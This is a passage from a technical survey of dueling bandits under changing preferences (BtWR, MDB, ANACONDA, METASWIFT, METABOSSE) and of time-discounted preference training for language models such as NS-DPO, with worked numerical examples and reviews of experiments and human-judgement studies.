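Kolpaczki and colleagues propose an algorithm for weak regret that needs neither T nor S. Beat the Winner Reset, or BtWR, keeps one arm as the incumbent and the others in a queue. The incumbent duels the first arm in the queue until one of them reaches a target number of wins. The loser goes to the back of the queue, and the winner becomes or remains the incumbent. In the incumbent's c-th series, the target is

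(log(c(c + 1)) + 2) / (4Δ²) − ½

rounded up, where Δ is the smallest lead that any winner has over another arm. The target grows while the incumbent keeps winning, which makes an accidental defeat less and less likely. When the incumbent loses, c returns to 1.

In the example, Δ is 0.2, so the first series is played to 17 wins and the tenth to 42. After 20,000 duels, the incumbent has won about 200 series in a row, and the target is 79. When the preferences change, at most three other styles are ahead of the new winner in the queue. Each series lasts at most 157 duels, so the new winner gets its turn within about 470 duels and will very probably win. An older algorithm, Beat the Winner, raises the target after every series even if the incumbent loses, so it takes longer to recover from each successive change.

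The reset replaces a memory length, but it requires another piece of advance knowledge. In the journal version, Kolpaczki, Hüllermeier and Bengs, in *Piecewise-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, state that BtWR must know Δ. With S again counting stretches, their bound on the number of duels without the winner is

22KS log(K + T) / Δ²

In the example this is about 158,000, more than the total number of duels. If preferences never change, the bound is 20K log K/Δ². This does not grow with the horizon, because the learner incurs no weak regret when it tests challengers against the winner.

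Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that when the best arm's lead over the others can be arbitrarily small, worst-case weak regret is at least of order √(SKT), the same rate as for strong regret. The rate is no better even though comparisons that include the best arm add no weak regret.

### Detecting changes in pairwise preferences

Their second approach, Monitored Dueling Bandits (MDB), adds change detection to any dueling algorithm designed for fixed preferences. MDB regularly interrupts this base algorithm to duel every pair of arms in turn. For each pair, it keeps the last w results of these test duels and compares the number of wins in the older and newer halves. If the difference exceeds a threshold, MDB discards all data and restarts the base algorithm.

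MDB requires T, S and the size of the smallest change to be detected as inputs, where the size of a change is the largest shift in any entry of the preference matrix. In the example this size is 0.4, and the recommended settings are a window of 796 results per pair and test duels in 28% of rounds. Filling the windows for all ten pairs takes about 27,900 duels, but changes are only 20,000 duels apart. The proof doesn't apply here because it requires the time between changes to be at least twice the filling time. The extra regret from monitoring grows like K instead of √K because MDB has to test every pair.

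DETECT is the version for weak regret. It first runs the base algorithm for a set number of rounds to find the likely winner, then duels that arm against each of the others in turn until it detects a change. If the base algorithm found the right arm, these duels add no weak regret. DETECT needs only K − 1 windows. In the example, each window holds 2,304 results, so filling all four takes about 9,200 duels. The proof covers stretches of 20,000 duels if the base algorithm can find the winner within about 6,200.

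| Algorithm | Type of regret | What it must know | Time scale in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEX3.S | Strong | T, and S or V | Tuned to stretches of 20,000 duels |
| BtWR | Weak | Smallest lead of any winner | New winner gets its turn within about 470 duels |
| MDB | Strong | T, S and the size of the smallest change | Windows fill in 27,900 duels |
| DETECT | Weak | T, the smallest change in a winner's probabilities, and how long the base algorithm needs | Windows fill in 9,200 duels |

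Kolpaczki and colleagues tested the algorithms on 500 random problems per setting, with five or ten arms and, in most tests, a million rounds. Each winner had a lead of at least 0.1, and at each change at least one of the old winner's probabilities moved by 0.6. BtWR and DETECT had lower weak regret than Beat the Winner, whose regret jumped more at each change. MDB had lower strong regret than both DEX3.S and its own base algorithm run without a detector.

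These tests suit change detection well because the changes were large and evenly spaced, the winner changed every time, and the algorithms received the correct parameters. However, MDB also did best in a test with five arms and 20 stretches of 50,000 rounds. The formulas in its proof require stretches of about 64,000 rounds in that setting, so MDB can work outside the conditions of its theorem. No test included small or gradual changes, so the results don't show that MDB is better than DEX3.S when preferences drift.

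### Where windows and discounting stand

MDB and DETECT use windows only to detect changes. Between alarms, the base algorithm uses all its data, so neither method is a dueling version of SW-UCB. The other early papers don't provide one either. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) names three earlier works on K-armed dueling bandits with switching preferences. Saha and Gupta use mixing, Kleine Buening and Saha use elimination with restarts, and Kolpaczki and colleagues use resets or change detection.

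A learner could estimate each pairwise probability from the last τ rounds and add a bonus for uncertainty, as SW-UCB does for rewards, but it would have to divide those rounds among K(K − 1)/2 pairs. With five arms and a window of 1,070 rounds, playing all pairs equally often gives about 107 results per pair. The standard error is then about 0.05, which is small enough to detect a lead of 0.2 but not one of 0.05.

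*Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues, introduces discounted preference bandits for robots that learn from a user's comparisons of possible behaviours. The method fits its parameters to discounted comparisons and has a no-regret guarantee, meaning that average regret per round goes to zero. Discounting therefore has a proven guarantee for learning from comparisons when preferences depend on features, but not for arbitrary K × K preference matrices.

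The discounted methods for logistic rewards that Lee and Oh compare are closely related to dueling bandit methods, but their regret bounds do not carry over directly to dueling bandits. A learner could treat a pair of answers as one option, described by the difference between their features, with a reward of 1 if the first answer wins. The highest expected reward would then come from pairing the best answer with the worst, whereas low dueling regret requires two good answers. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proves a regret bound for discounting old comparisons, but its learner learns from a fixed dataset and doesn't choose which answers to compare.

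Work on ranking and tuning often deals with continuous options, such as the settings of a search engine. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits for Online Learning to Rank* (Shiyin Lu and others, 2022) tracks the best setting as users' utilities change. The algorithm in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) compares two settings on opposite sides of the current one and moves towards the preferred side. Its regret is of order T^(3/4)√(1 + P/D), where P is the total distance the comparison point moves and D is the diameter of the set of options. It runs about log T copies with different step sizes, all learning from the same duel, and gives more weight to the copies that do well. The algorithm has no window. Step size plays the role of memory length instead, since larger steps make a copy follow recent comparisons more closely.

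## Dueling bandits with an unknown amount of preference change, 2022–2026

The best guarantees for DEX3.S and MDB require the learner to know how much preferences will change. Kleine Buening and Saha removed this requirement in 2022 with ANACONDA, which extends META's approach from numerical rewards to duels. It drops bad arms, re-tests them at random times and restarts when no good arm is left. Its regret depends on how many times the Condorcet winner changes.

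The number of winner changes can be far below S, because most entries in the preference matrix don't involve the winner. Even when one of the winner's own probabilities changes, the winner stays the same unless that probability crosses ½.

### How ANACONDA works

ANACONDA keeps an active set of arms, from which it chooses duels, and a good set of arms that it has not yet ruled out. Each episode starts with all K arms in both sets. ANACONDA then works as follows:

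1. Draw two arms independently from the active set, each with equal probability, and duel them.
2. Update an estimate of every arm's lead over every other arm, where a lead is the probability of winning minus ½. With n active arms, the estimate for a over b is n² − ½ if the learner drew a first and b second and a won, and −½ otherwise. This is correct on average while both arms are active.
3. Drop an arm if another arm's estimated leads over it, summed over some stretch of m rounds, exceed C log(T) K√m, where C is a constant.
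4. At random times, start a replay, which puts every arm back into the active set for 2, 4, 8 or more rounds. A replay of m rounds starts in the s-th round of an episode with probability 1/√(ms). Arms that have left the good set stay out of it.
5. When the good set is empty, discard all data and begin a new episode.

Suppose analogies become the winner after the learner has dropped them. Duels between the remaining styles cannot reveal this, but a replay brings analogies back. If the replay lasts long enough, analogies build up a large lead over the old winner, and ANACONDA drops the old winner from the good set. With high probability, ANACONDA restarts only if the winner has changed during the episode.

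An episode of n rounds has on average about 2√(n/m) replays of m rounds. For example, an episode of 100,000 rounds has about 79 replays of 64 rounds, 20 of 1,024 and five of 16,384. Ignoring factors of K and logarithms, each replay of m rounds adds regret of order √m before it drops the bad arms again. The total for each length is therefore about 2√n, so ANACONDA can look for changes of every size without adding much more regret for one size than for another.

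The proof for META compares every arm with a good arm that the learner keeps playing. This works with numerical rewards because the gap between arms A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Leads in duels need not add up in this way, so Kleine Buening and Saha compare each arm directly with the current winner, which works only while the winner stays the same.

With S_w for the number of winner changes, the regret is of order

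K√((S_w + 1)T)

up to a factor of log³ T. This is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √K. In the earlier example of five styles, 100,000 duels and four changes of winner, the rate is about 3,540, compared with about 1,580 for a learner that knows the number of changes. DEX3.S without that knowledge also has a rate of about 3,540 here, but its rate grows faster as changes become more frequent. With 19 changes, it would be about 14,100, and ANACONDA's would be about 7,100.

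These figures omit log³ T, which is about 1,500 at this horizon. The rule for dropping arms is also slow. With C = 1, an arm that trails the winner by 0.2 stays in the good set for about 83,000 rounds, but the winner changes every 20,000. The theorem is good evidence that a learner can adapt to an unknown number of changes, but its guarantee is too weak to be useful in an example of this size.

### Two conditions on preferences

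ANACONDA's regret bound depends on the total number of changes of winner, including brief or tiny ones. In 2023, Suk and Agarwal asked whether a dueling learner could match META, whose regret depends only on significant shifts. These shifts are defined for duels as they are for META, except that an arm's regret in each round is the current winner's lead over it. The target is regret of order √(K(S̃+1)T), where S̃ is the unknown number of significant shifts.

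The answer depends on two conditions. Both assume that the arms have an order in each round, which may change from round to round. For any three arms with i above j and j above k:

- Strong stochastic transitivity requires i's lead over k to be at least as large as i's lead over j and j's lead over k.
- The stochastic triangle inequality requires i's lead over k to be no larger than the sum of those two leads.

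Three probabilities determine the whole preference matrix for three answer styles. In each of these matrices, short answers rank above worked examples, and worked examples rank above analogies:

| Matrix | Short beats worked | Worked beats analogy | Short beats analogy | Strong transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | holds | holds |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | fails | holds |
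| C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | holds | fails |

The first two leads are 0.1 and 0.2, so the third must be between 0.2 and 0.3 to satisfy both conditions. In all three matrices, the short answer is the Condorcet winner, so having a Condorcet winner guarantees neither condition. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies both. If neighbouring styles differ by 1 in reward, the three probabilities are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.88, and the last is within the allowed range of 0.73 to 0.96.

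### An environment where no learner can find the safe arm

Suk and Agarwal prove that neither condition is enough by itself. In their main construction, a coin toss determines the preferences in each round, and the learner never sees the coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Short beats analogy | 1 | 0 |
| Short beats worked | ½ + ε | ½ − ε |
| Worked beats analogy | ½ + ε | ½ − ε |

The short answer wins on heads and the analogy on tails. The worked example always trails the winner by ε. With ε = 0.0005, a learner that always chose it would have a regret of 500 over a million rounds. This is below the threshold for significant regret, which is √(KT), or about 1,730 here, so there are no significant shifts.

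The learner cannot discover that the worked example is safe. Averaged over the coin flips, each style wins exactly half of its duels against every other style, so the feedback would look the same if the short answer or the analogy were the safe style. A learner that chooses an unsafe style loses ½ in half of the rounds, or ¼ per round on average. If each style is equally likely to be the safe one, every learner therefore loses about 1/6 per round. Suk and Agarwal's theorem gives a slightly weaker lower bound of T/8 over T rounds, or 125,000 over a million rounds.

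These matrices satisfy strong transitivity but violate the triangle inequality, because the winner's lead over the worst style is ½ and the other two leads add up to only 2ε. Under the triangle inequality, a style that nearly matches the winner must beat the worst style almost every time. The worked example would then win about 75% of its duels against either of the others, which the learner would soon detect. The learner could also identify the safe arm from numerical rewards, because an arm that is nearly the best in every round has nearly the highest total reward.

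A second construction satisfies the triangle inequality but violates strong transitivity. The safe style loses to both of the others by a tiny margin in every round, while the other two randomly alternate between always winning and always losing against each other. Worst-case regret is again proportional to T.

Both constructions are consistent with the earlier guarantees. In each, the winner changes in about half of all rounds and V is about T/2, so the bounds for DEX3.S and ANACONDA exceed the number of rounds.

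No memory length helps in the coin-toss environment, because the average result for any pair tends to ½ however much of the past the learner uses. An environment with fixed preferences also has no significant shifts, yet a learner can achieve regret of order √(KT) there. The number of significant shifts alone therefore doesn't determine how difficult preferences are to track. The difficulty also depends on whether results for one pair give information about other pairs. A learner that uses a Bradley–Terry model assumes they do, but this may not hold for the users' actual preferences.

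The construction is extreme, since tastes rarely reverse at random from one comparison to the next. If each reversal lasted long enough, ANACONDA could track it. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every sequence of preferences, but it may still be possible to track slow drift in real preferences when one of the conditions fails.

### METASWIFT: tracking significant shifts

When both conditions hold, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm METASWIFT achieves the target rate, up to a factor of log³ T. The proof relies on an inequality for any arms b and c:

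winner's lead over c ≤ 2 × winner's lead over b + b's lead over c

If arm b is nearly as good as the winner, the learner can judge arm c by its results against b. The learner doesn't need to know which arm is the winner, and the winner may change every round.

METASWIFT puts a candidate arm into every duel and draws the opponent at random from the active arms. It drops an arm when the candidates' total lead over it across m rounds exceeds C log(T)√(Km). It replaces the candidate when an active arm's total lead over the sequence of past candidates exceeds the same threshold. Replays and restarts work as in ANACONDA.

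METASWIFT needs fewer rounds to explore because it compares arms with the candidate. With five active arms, ANACONDA draws a given ordered pair of arms in only one round out of 25, while METASWIFT compares the candidate with a given arm in one round out of five. This reduces the factor of K in the regret to √K. In the example with C = 1, METASWIFT would need about 17,000 rounds to drop an arm that trails the candidate by 0.2, compared with 83,000 for ANACONDA.

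Older algorithms for fixed preferences need fewer duels because they learn a rough ranking of the arms. This doesn't work when preferences change, because the ranking can change in every round without causing a significant shift. METASWIFT instead tracks how much regret the candidate arms have accumulated.

Suk and Agarwal tested the algorithms on ten arms over 50,000 rounds. The preferences followed a Bradley–Terry model in which each arm beat the one ranked just below it two times out of three, and each change shuffled the ranking. The table gives average regret over 50 runs. Interleaved Filtering is an older algorithm for fixed preferences.

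| Algorithm | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Interleaved Filtering | 140 | 14,142 |
| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

METASWIFT had 37% less regret than ANACONDA in both cases, but when preferences did not change, its regret was 22 times that of Interleaved Filtering. Four changes increased METASWIFT's regret by only about 10%, which suggests that most of it came from slow elimination and repeated testing rather than the changes. Suk and Agarwal tuned the constants of all methods on similar simulated problems, so the results don't show how well the theoretical settings would work. They also did not include DEX3.S in the comparison.

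### Choosing what to track

All of these guarantees assume that a Condorcet winner exists in every round. In the following cycle, short answers beat worked examples, worked examples beat analogies and analogies beat short answers:

| | vs short answer | vs worked example | vs analogy | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Worked example | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
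| Analogy | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

There is no Condorcet winner, so Condorcet regret is undefined, but the worked example has the highest Borda score. Suppose the analogy's chance of beating the short answer falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The cycle disappears and the short answer becomes the Condorcet winner, with a 0.6 chance of beating each of the others. Its Borda score rises to 0.60, still below the worked example's 0.65. A learner that targets the Condorcet winner should now switch to short answers, while one that targets the highest Borda score should keep giving worked examples.

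No learner can do well on both targets. Always choosing the short answer gives a Borda regret of 0.05 per round, and always choosing the worked example gives a Condorcet regret of 0.1 per round. The best compromise is to choose the short answer two thirds of the time, which gives a regret of 1/30 per round on each target. In 2024, Suk and Agarwal used a similar matrix to prove that every learner has regret of at least T/45 on some target, even when all preferences are fixed and known. The learner's target must therefore be set before its memory length.

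Their weighted Borda score makes this choice explicit. It gives every opponent b a weight w(b), with the weights adding up to 1, and scores arm a by

Σ over b of w(b) P(a, b)

Equal weights produce the same ranking as the ordinary Borda score. Putting all the weight on the Condorcet winner turns weighted regret into Condorcet regret. After the cycle in the example has disappeared, the worked example scores higher than the short answer exactly when the analogy has more than 25% of the weight. If the weights represent how often users would otherwise receive each style, the target can change even if users' preferences stay the same.

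### Tracking the Borda winner

A learner can track significant changes of the Borda winner without assuming transitivity, the triangle inequality or a Condorcet winner. The coin-toss environment does not prevent this, because the arm in the worked example trails the Borda winner by about 0.25 in every round. That arm is therefore no longer safe, and the changes count as significant.

The drawback is a slower rate, because the learner has to keep dueling poor arms. Suk and Agarwal's algorithm, METABOSSE, drops arms from its main set but still draws from all K arms with probability (K/t)^(1/3), where t is the number of rounds since the current copy of the algorithm started. With five styles, this probability is 17% after 1,000 rounds and 3.7% after 100,000. Each replay starts again with a high exploration rate, so METABOSSE doesn't need advance information about how long preferences will stay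 the same.

Over L stretches of T/L rounds each, the minimax Borda rate for fixed preferences adds up to

K^(1/3)L^(1/3)T^(2/3)

METABOSSE matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, where L counts only the stretches between significant changes. In the example with five stretches, the rate is about 6,300, while the rate of DEX3.S for the Borda target is about 19,500 even when it is given the number of changes. However, METABOSSE requires much more computation, because its running time grows like KT² instead of KT.

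Under a variation budget V, the best rate is (KV)^(1/4)T^(3/4) + K^(1/3)T^(2/3). In the hard case behind the first term, each stretch lasts about

K^(1/4)(T/V)^(3/4)

rounds, compared with K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3) for Condorcet regret. For three styles, a million rounds and V = 1, these are about 42,000 and 14,000 rounds. The amount of change is the same, but the Borda learner needs a memory about three times as long because it collects useful comparisons more slowly.

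Condorcet regret and Borda regret can require different exploration even when the same arm is best under both. Suppose two arms are equally likely to beat each other, but one beats a poor third arm with probability 0.9 and the other with a slightly higher probability. Either of the two is optimal for Condorcet regret, but to minimize Borda regret the learner has to find out which is better, and it can do so only through duels with the third arm. Suk and Agarwal prove that any learner with Borda regret of order T^(2/3) must also have Condorcet regret of that order, rather than √T, in some problems of this kind.

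Weighted scores also lead to a new result for the Condorcet target. If the winner does at least as well against every opponent as any other arm does, the regret is of order K^(2/3)S_a^(1/3)T^(2/3), even if the remaining arms form cycles. Here S_a counts the stretches in which a single arm stays close to the current winner against every opponent. If two of ten styles are almost equally good and alternate as winner every round, ANACONDA's bound exceeds T, but the new rate is only about 46,000 over a million rounds.

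### Mixed winners and results since 2025

When there is no Condorcet winner, an algorithm can also target the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of arms that wins at least half of its duels against every arm. In the cycle above, this mixture is two thirds short answers, one sixth worked examples and one sixth analogies, so the Borda winner is chosen with probability only one sixth. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) treats dueling bandits as a two-player game in which the von Neumann winner is an equilibrium strategy. It cites earlier work with regret of order √(sT) when the von Neumann winner is unique and mixes s arms. Suk and Agarwal left open the problem of tracking a von Neumann winner that changes over time.

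*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) lets the learner compare more than two arms at once and covers both fixed and arbitrarily changing preferences. For the Condorcet target, however, it assumes that the same arm wins in every round, though the margins may change. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (2025) uses Borda scores for problems where the two options being compared also influence the situations the learner meets later. Ordinary dueling bandits don't model this effect.

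For continuous options, Lu and colleagues assume that the result of each comparison depends on the difference between the two options' hidden costs. This rules out the cycles that arbitrary preference matrices allow. Their method converts comparisons into estimates of the cost function's slope, so the learner can use standard algorithms for changing cost functions.

Change detection remains less developed for dueling bandits than for reward-based bandits. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests DAL in nine bandit settings, none of which uses pairwise preferences.

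## Discounting old preference data when training language models, 2024–2026

A dueling bandit algorithm chooses which answers to compare and updates after each result, whereas a language model is usually trained on stored comparisons that people made earlier. Choosing a memory length then means choosing how much weight to give each stored comparison based on its age.

### How language models learn from comparisons

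Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. To make its answers more useful, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to score answers to match these choices, typically through the Bradley–Terry model. The language model then learns to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from a fixed earlier version, the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute DPO's popularity to this difference, since reward models make RLHF more expensive and less stable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats RLHF and DPO as mathematically connected uses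 of the same labels.

The connection is a formula for the ideal model. Let π(a) be the probability that the language model gives answer a to some prompt, and π₀(a) the same probability for the reference model. For a given reward r, the best compromise between reward and penalty makes π(a) proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

r(a) = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + a constant

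The constant is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another. The model's implied chance that a beats a′ is therefore σ(h), where σ is the logistic curve and

h = β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β log(π(a′)/π₀(a′))

DPO minimises the sum of −log σ(h) over all comparisons, with a as the preferred answer in each.

Before training, the model equals the reference model, so h is 0 and the implied chance is 50%. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the other answer a tenth as likely, then with β = 0.1, h is 0.46 and the implied chance is 61%. Over an answer of 100 words, a factor of ten amounts to only about 2.3% per word.

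DPO gives all comparisons equal weight. If users once preferred worked examples and now prefer short answers, the old and new labels contradict each other. DPO treats the contradiction as noise and tends to learn the majority preference, which may be out of date.

### NS-DPO and SW-DPO

Seongho Son, William Bankes and colleagues proposed a discounted version, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, which they revised in 2025. They let the reward depend on time, so that the chance of a beating a′ at time step t is

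σ(r(a, t) − r(a′, t))

This is a time-varying Bradley–Terry model. The aim is to match preferences at the current step, T, using comparisons from steps 1 to T − 1. NS-DPO keeps the DPO loss but gives a comparison from step t the weight γ^(T−t−1):

Σ −γ^(T−t−1) log σ(h)

The newest comparisons have a weight of 1, and γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. Discounted linear and logistic bandits weight their data the same way. The only extra requirement is a time stamp for each comparison, and training takes no more computation than DPO.

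The memory length, 1/(1−γ), is measured in time steps, each of which may be a day or a month and can contain many comparisons. With γ = 0.95, the memory length is 20 steps, and a comparison 50 steps older than the newest has a weight of 0.08. The sliding-window variant, SW-DPO, uses only comparisons from the last w steps.

### A guarantee for slow, even drift

The theorem for NS-DPO covers log-linear policies, where π(a) is proportional to exp(⟨φ(a), θ⟩) for a fixed vector φ(a) of d features. It also assumes that:

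- the path length of the best θ does not exceed a known budget B
- every time step contributes a number of comparisons between two fixed limits
- the reference model's answers vary in every direction of feature space.

With the discount factor

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT))

the trained model's expected reward at time T falls short of the optimum by at most order d√B · n^(−1/4), up to logarithms, where n is the number of comparisons. Son and colleagues call this shortfall regret, but it is the loss of one finished model at one moment, not a total over rounds.

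Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas four times as many are enough at the n^(−1/2) rate that standard offline methods achieve with fixed rewards. Each step has a limited number of comparisons, so more data also means a longer history. Preferences must change more and more slowly for B to stay fixed as the history grows. If they keep changing at the same speed, B grows in proportion to T and the bound never shrinks.

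The formula for γ is the one that Wang and colleagues use for weighted bandits. For a memory of m steps, the theorem's bound has the familiar form

1/√m + mB/T

ignoring constants and factors of d. The recommended memory of √(dT/B) steps leaves the first term, the noise, at order T^(−1/4). Balancing the two terms would instead give a memory of order (T/B)^(2/3) and an error of order T^(−1/3), the same scaling as for a single drifting mean. The choice of γ, rather than the bound itself, is therefore responsible for the n^(−1/4) rate.

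However, the theorem can't hold for every drift within the budget. Suppose preferences reverse between the last recorded step and time T. The stored data contain no trace of the reversal, so no training method can respond to it, and increasing n doesn't reduce the loss. The proof fails in this case because it applies an inequality to each movement of θ separately, although the inequality is valid only on average over all steps. This does no harm if θ moves at a steady pace or moved long ago, but the theorem doesn't cover a sudden change just before training, which needs a separate argument.

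### Tests with simulated drift

The first test uses a log-linear model with eight features and 16 possible answers, so it is close to the setting of the theorem. There are 100 time steps with 20 comparisons each. The preference vector stays fixed for 33 steps, rotates 90 degrees over the next 33, and then stays fixed again. Son and colleagues tested the trained model on 100 pairs from step 101 and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured reward accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer the higher implied reward.

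The experiments tested discount factors from 0.3 to 0.9 and windows of 33 and 50 steps, with some further values in an appendix. NS-DPO and SW-DPO both did much better than DPO. The 33-step window is ideal here because it covers only the final stretch, when preferences are fixed. NS-DPO matched the final accuracy of SW-DPO with this window in fewer training steps, without knowing when the preference shift ended.

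Accuracy stayed above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, or memories of 2 to 33 steps. The preference vector moves about 3.1 in total, so the theorem's formula gives γ ≈ 0.94, well within this range. SW-DPO was more sensitive to window length. A ten-step window slowed training, while windows long enough to include data from the turn lowered accuracy. The wide safe range for γ is encouraging, but the test does little to penalize short memories, because preferences have been stable for over 30 steps by then and the model only has to rank pairs correctly, not estimate the size of the preference.

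The other experiments fine-tune Llama-2-7B, Meta's 2023 language model. One uses survey questions on global issues that people in several countries have answered. The labels follow American opinion for the first 33 steps, shift gradually over the next 33, and then follow opinion in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Son and colleagues kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries, and tested the model on new questions. NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 reached accuracies above 60%, while methods that ignore time stayed around 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO hardly helped.

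The next experiment replaces one automatic judge with another. Son and colleagues assigned 10,000 comparisons at random to 100 time steps. A reward model called PairRM labelled the early ones, and another, ArmoRM, took over at step 51, 66 or 81. The share of pairs on which the two disagree ranged from 50% to 100%. The later the switch, the more outdated labels the data contain. Discounting at γ = 0.95 changes their share of the total weight as follows:

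| ArmoRM takes over at step | Weight of old labels in DPO | Weight of old labels in NS-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 7% |
| 66 | 65% | 16% |
| 81 | 80% | 35% |

These shares explain much of the result. When most pairs reverse and the switch comes late, DPO learns the old preferences and NS-DPO learns the new ones, and their accuracy differs by up to 20 points. When the judges disagree on 70% of pairs or fewer, the methods perform about equally well.

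NS-DPO would probably learn the outdated preferences too if the switch came at step 90, because old labels outweigh new ones until about 14 steps after a switch. The experiment does not include a switch that late. With γ above about 0.968, NS-DPO would learn the outdated preferences even when the switch comes at step 81.

A third dataset has 15,000 comparisons of answers to potentially harmful requests. The labels first reward helpfulness and later safety. NS-DPO again did better than DPO, and its advantage grew as the switch moved closer to the present. When the change was gradual, the advantage was more than ten points. For the sudden switches, Son and colleagues used

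γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − c)

where c is the step at which the labels change. This gives comparisons from before the switch a weight of at most about 1%. A developer would rarely know c, and one who did could simply discard everything older. The experiment lacks this obvious comparison, so it doesn't show that discounting beats a well-timed restart.

When a single reward model labelled all the data, NS-DPO matched DPO, even though γ = 0.95 reduces the total weight of 10,000 comparisons to about 2,000. Llama-2-7B probably needs far fewer than 10,000 comparisons to learn one reward model's preferences, so discarding that weight does little harm. The result supports using a discount factor as a precaution when data are plentiful, but with a few hundred comparisons the loss of precision could matter.

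All of these experiments simulate drift, by mixing national surveys or switching between automatic judges. They show that discounting works when newer labels are better evidence of current preferences, but they can't show how often that is true or which γ suits the speed at which people change their minds. Reward accuracy measures only how well a model ranks given answers, not whether it writes better ones.

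### Stored comparisons and exploration

A bandit algorithm loses reward when it forgets old data, because it has to try inferior arms again to re-estimate them. With a stored dataset, people have already made the comparisons, so the only drawback of a shorter memory is noisier estimates.

The disadvantage is that training can't collect new comparisons to fill gaps in the data. If the reference model never wrote analogies, no weighting of the stored data can reveal that users have come to like them. According to *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025), the main theoretical difference between offline and online methods is that offline methods have to assume their data cover the relevant answers, while online methods explore. For NS-DPO, the recent data in particular must cover those answers, since old comparisons get very little weight.

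A model trained only once also stops adapting when training ends. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a 2026 study of whole populations, notes that a system strongly aligned to historical preferences becomes increasingly misaligned as norms change. A model trained with NS-DPO starts out closer to current preferences, but it must still be retrained as they change.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen and colleagues, describes a procedure for online RLHF. In each round, the current model writes new answers, people compare them, and the learner refits its reward model to every comparison so far. Under a linear model, the total regret grows like √T. The learner gives old and new comparisons the same weight, so if people's preferences changed after a long stable period, the new comparisons would take a long time to outweigh the old ones.

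Theoretical work on online RLHF has concentrated on which comparisons to request. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) request comparisons that target the reward differences that matter most for improving the model. Their regret bound has no term for drift and is of order T^((b+1)/(b+2)), where the parameter b > 0 balances reward against the risk of moving too far from the existing data. At b = 1, the bound is of order T^(2/3).

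*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) comes closer because it considers several sources of feedback and a cumulative budget for deviations in their preference probabilities. The budget resembles V, but it measures how imperfect the feedback is instead of how far the target moves.

Son and colleagues expect that NS-DPO would extend easily to online data. The loss would need no change, but the bandit results suggest that choosing which answers to collect feedback on would be harder. D-UCB returns to neglected arms because their exploration bonus grows. A language model that is trained with a discounted loss and then generates only the kind of answer it currently favours has no such mechanism, so it could miss an improvement in a kind it no longer generates. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed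 Bandits* (2026) still lists bandit methods for non-stationary feedback as a possible future improvement to alignment.

### How real judgements change

Discounting assumes that a newer answer is better evidence of what a person wants. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how stable such answers are. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient by eight features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

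On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

This instability made people's answers harder to predict. A Bradley–Terry neural network's error rate was 16 points higher for the 153 participants whose answers and models were both unstable than for the 147 whose answers and models were both stable. Models trained on one session of the unstable group also became less accurate over later questions. This decline was clear for three of the four training sessions and marginal for the fourth.

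Whether discounting is the right response to this decline depends on the cause. Recent answers deserve more weight if people have thought further and changed their view, but if they are tired or answering at random, discounting only reduces the sample. Some participants relied on fewer features over time, which could reflect either clearer views or fatigue. The measure of unstable answers doesn't identify the cause, because it combines repeats within a session with repeats days apart. Keswani and colleagues conclude that reweighting methods such as NS-DPO may suit legitimate changes, while random changes need methods that tolerate noise. They add that choices alone don't show which kind of change has occurred.

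Evidence from a much longer period comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and choose a winner, declare a tie or say that both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters also became harsher, so new visitors don't fully explain the rise.

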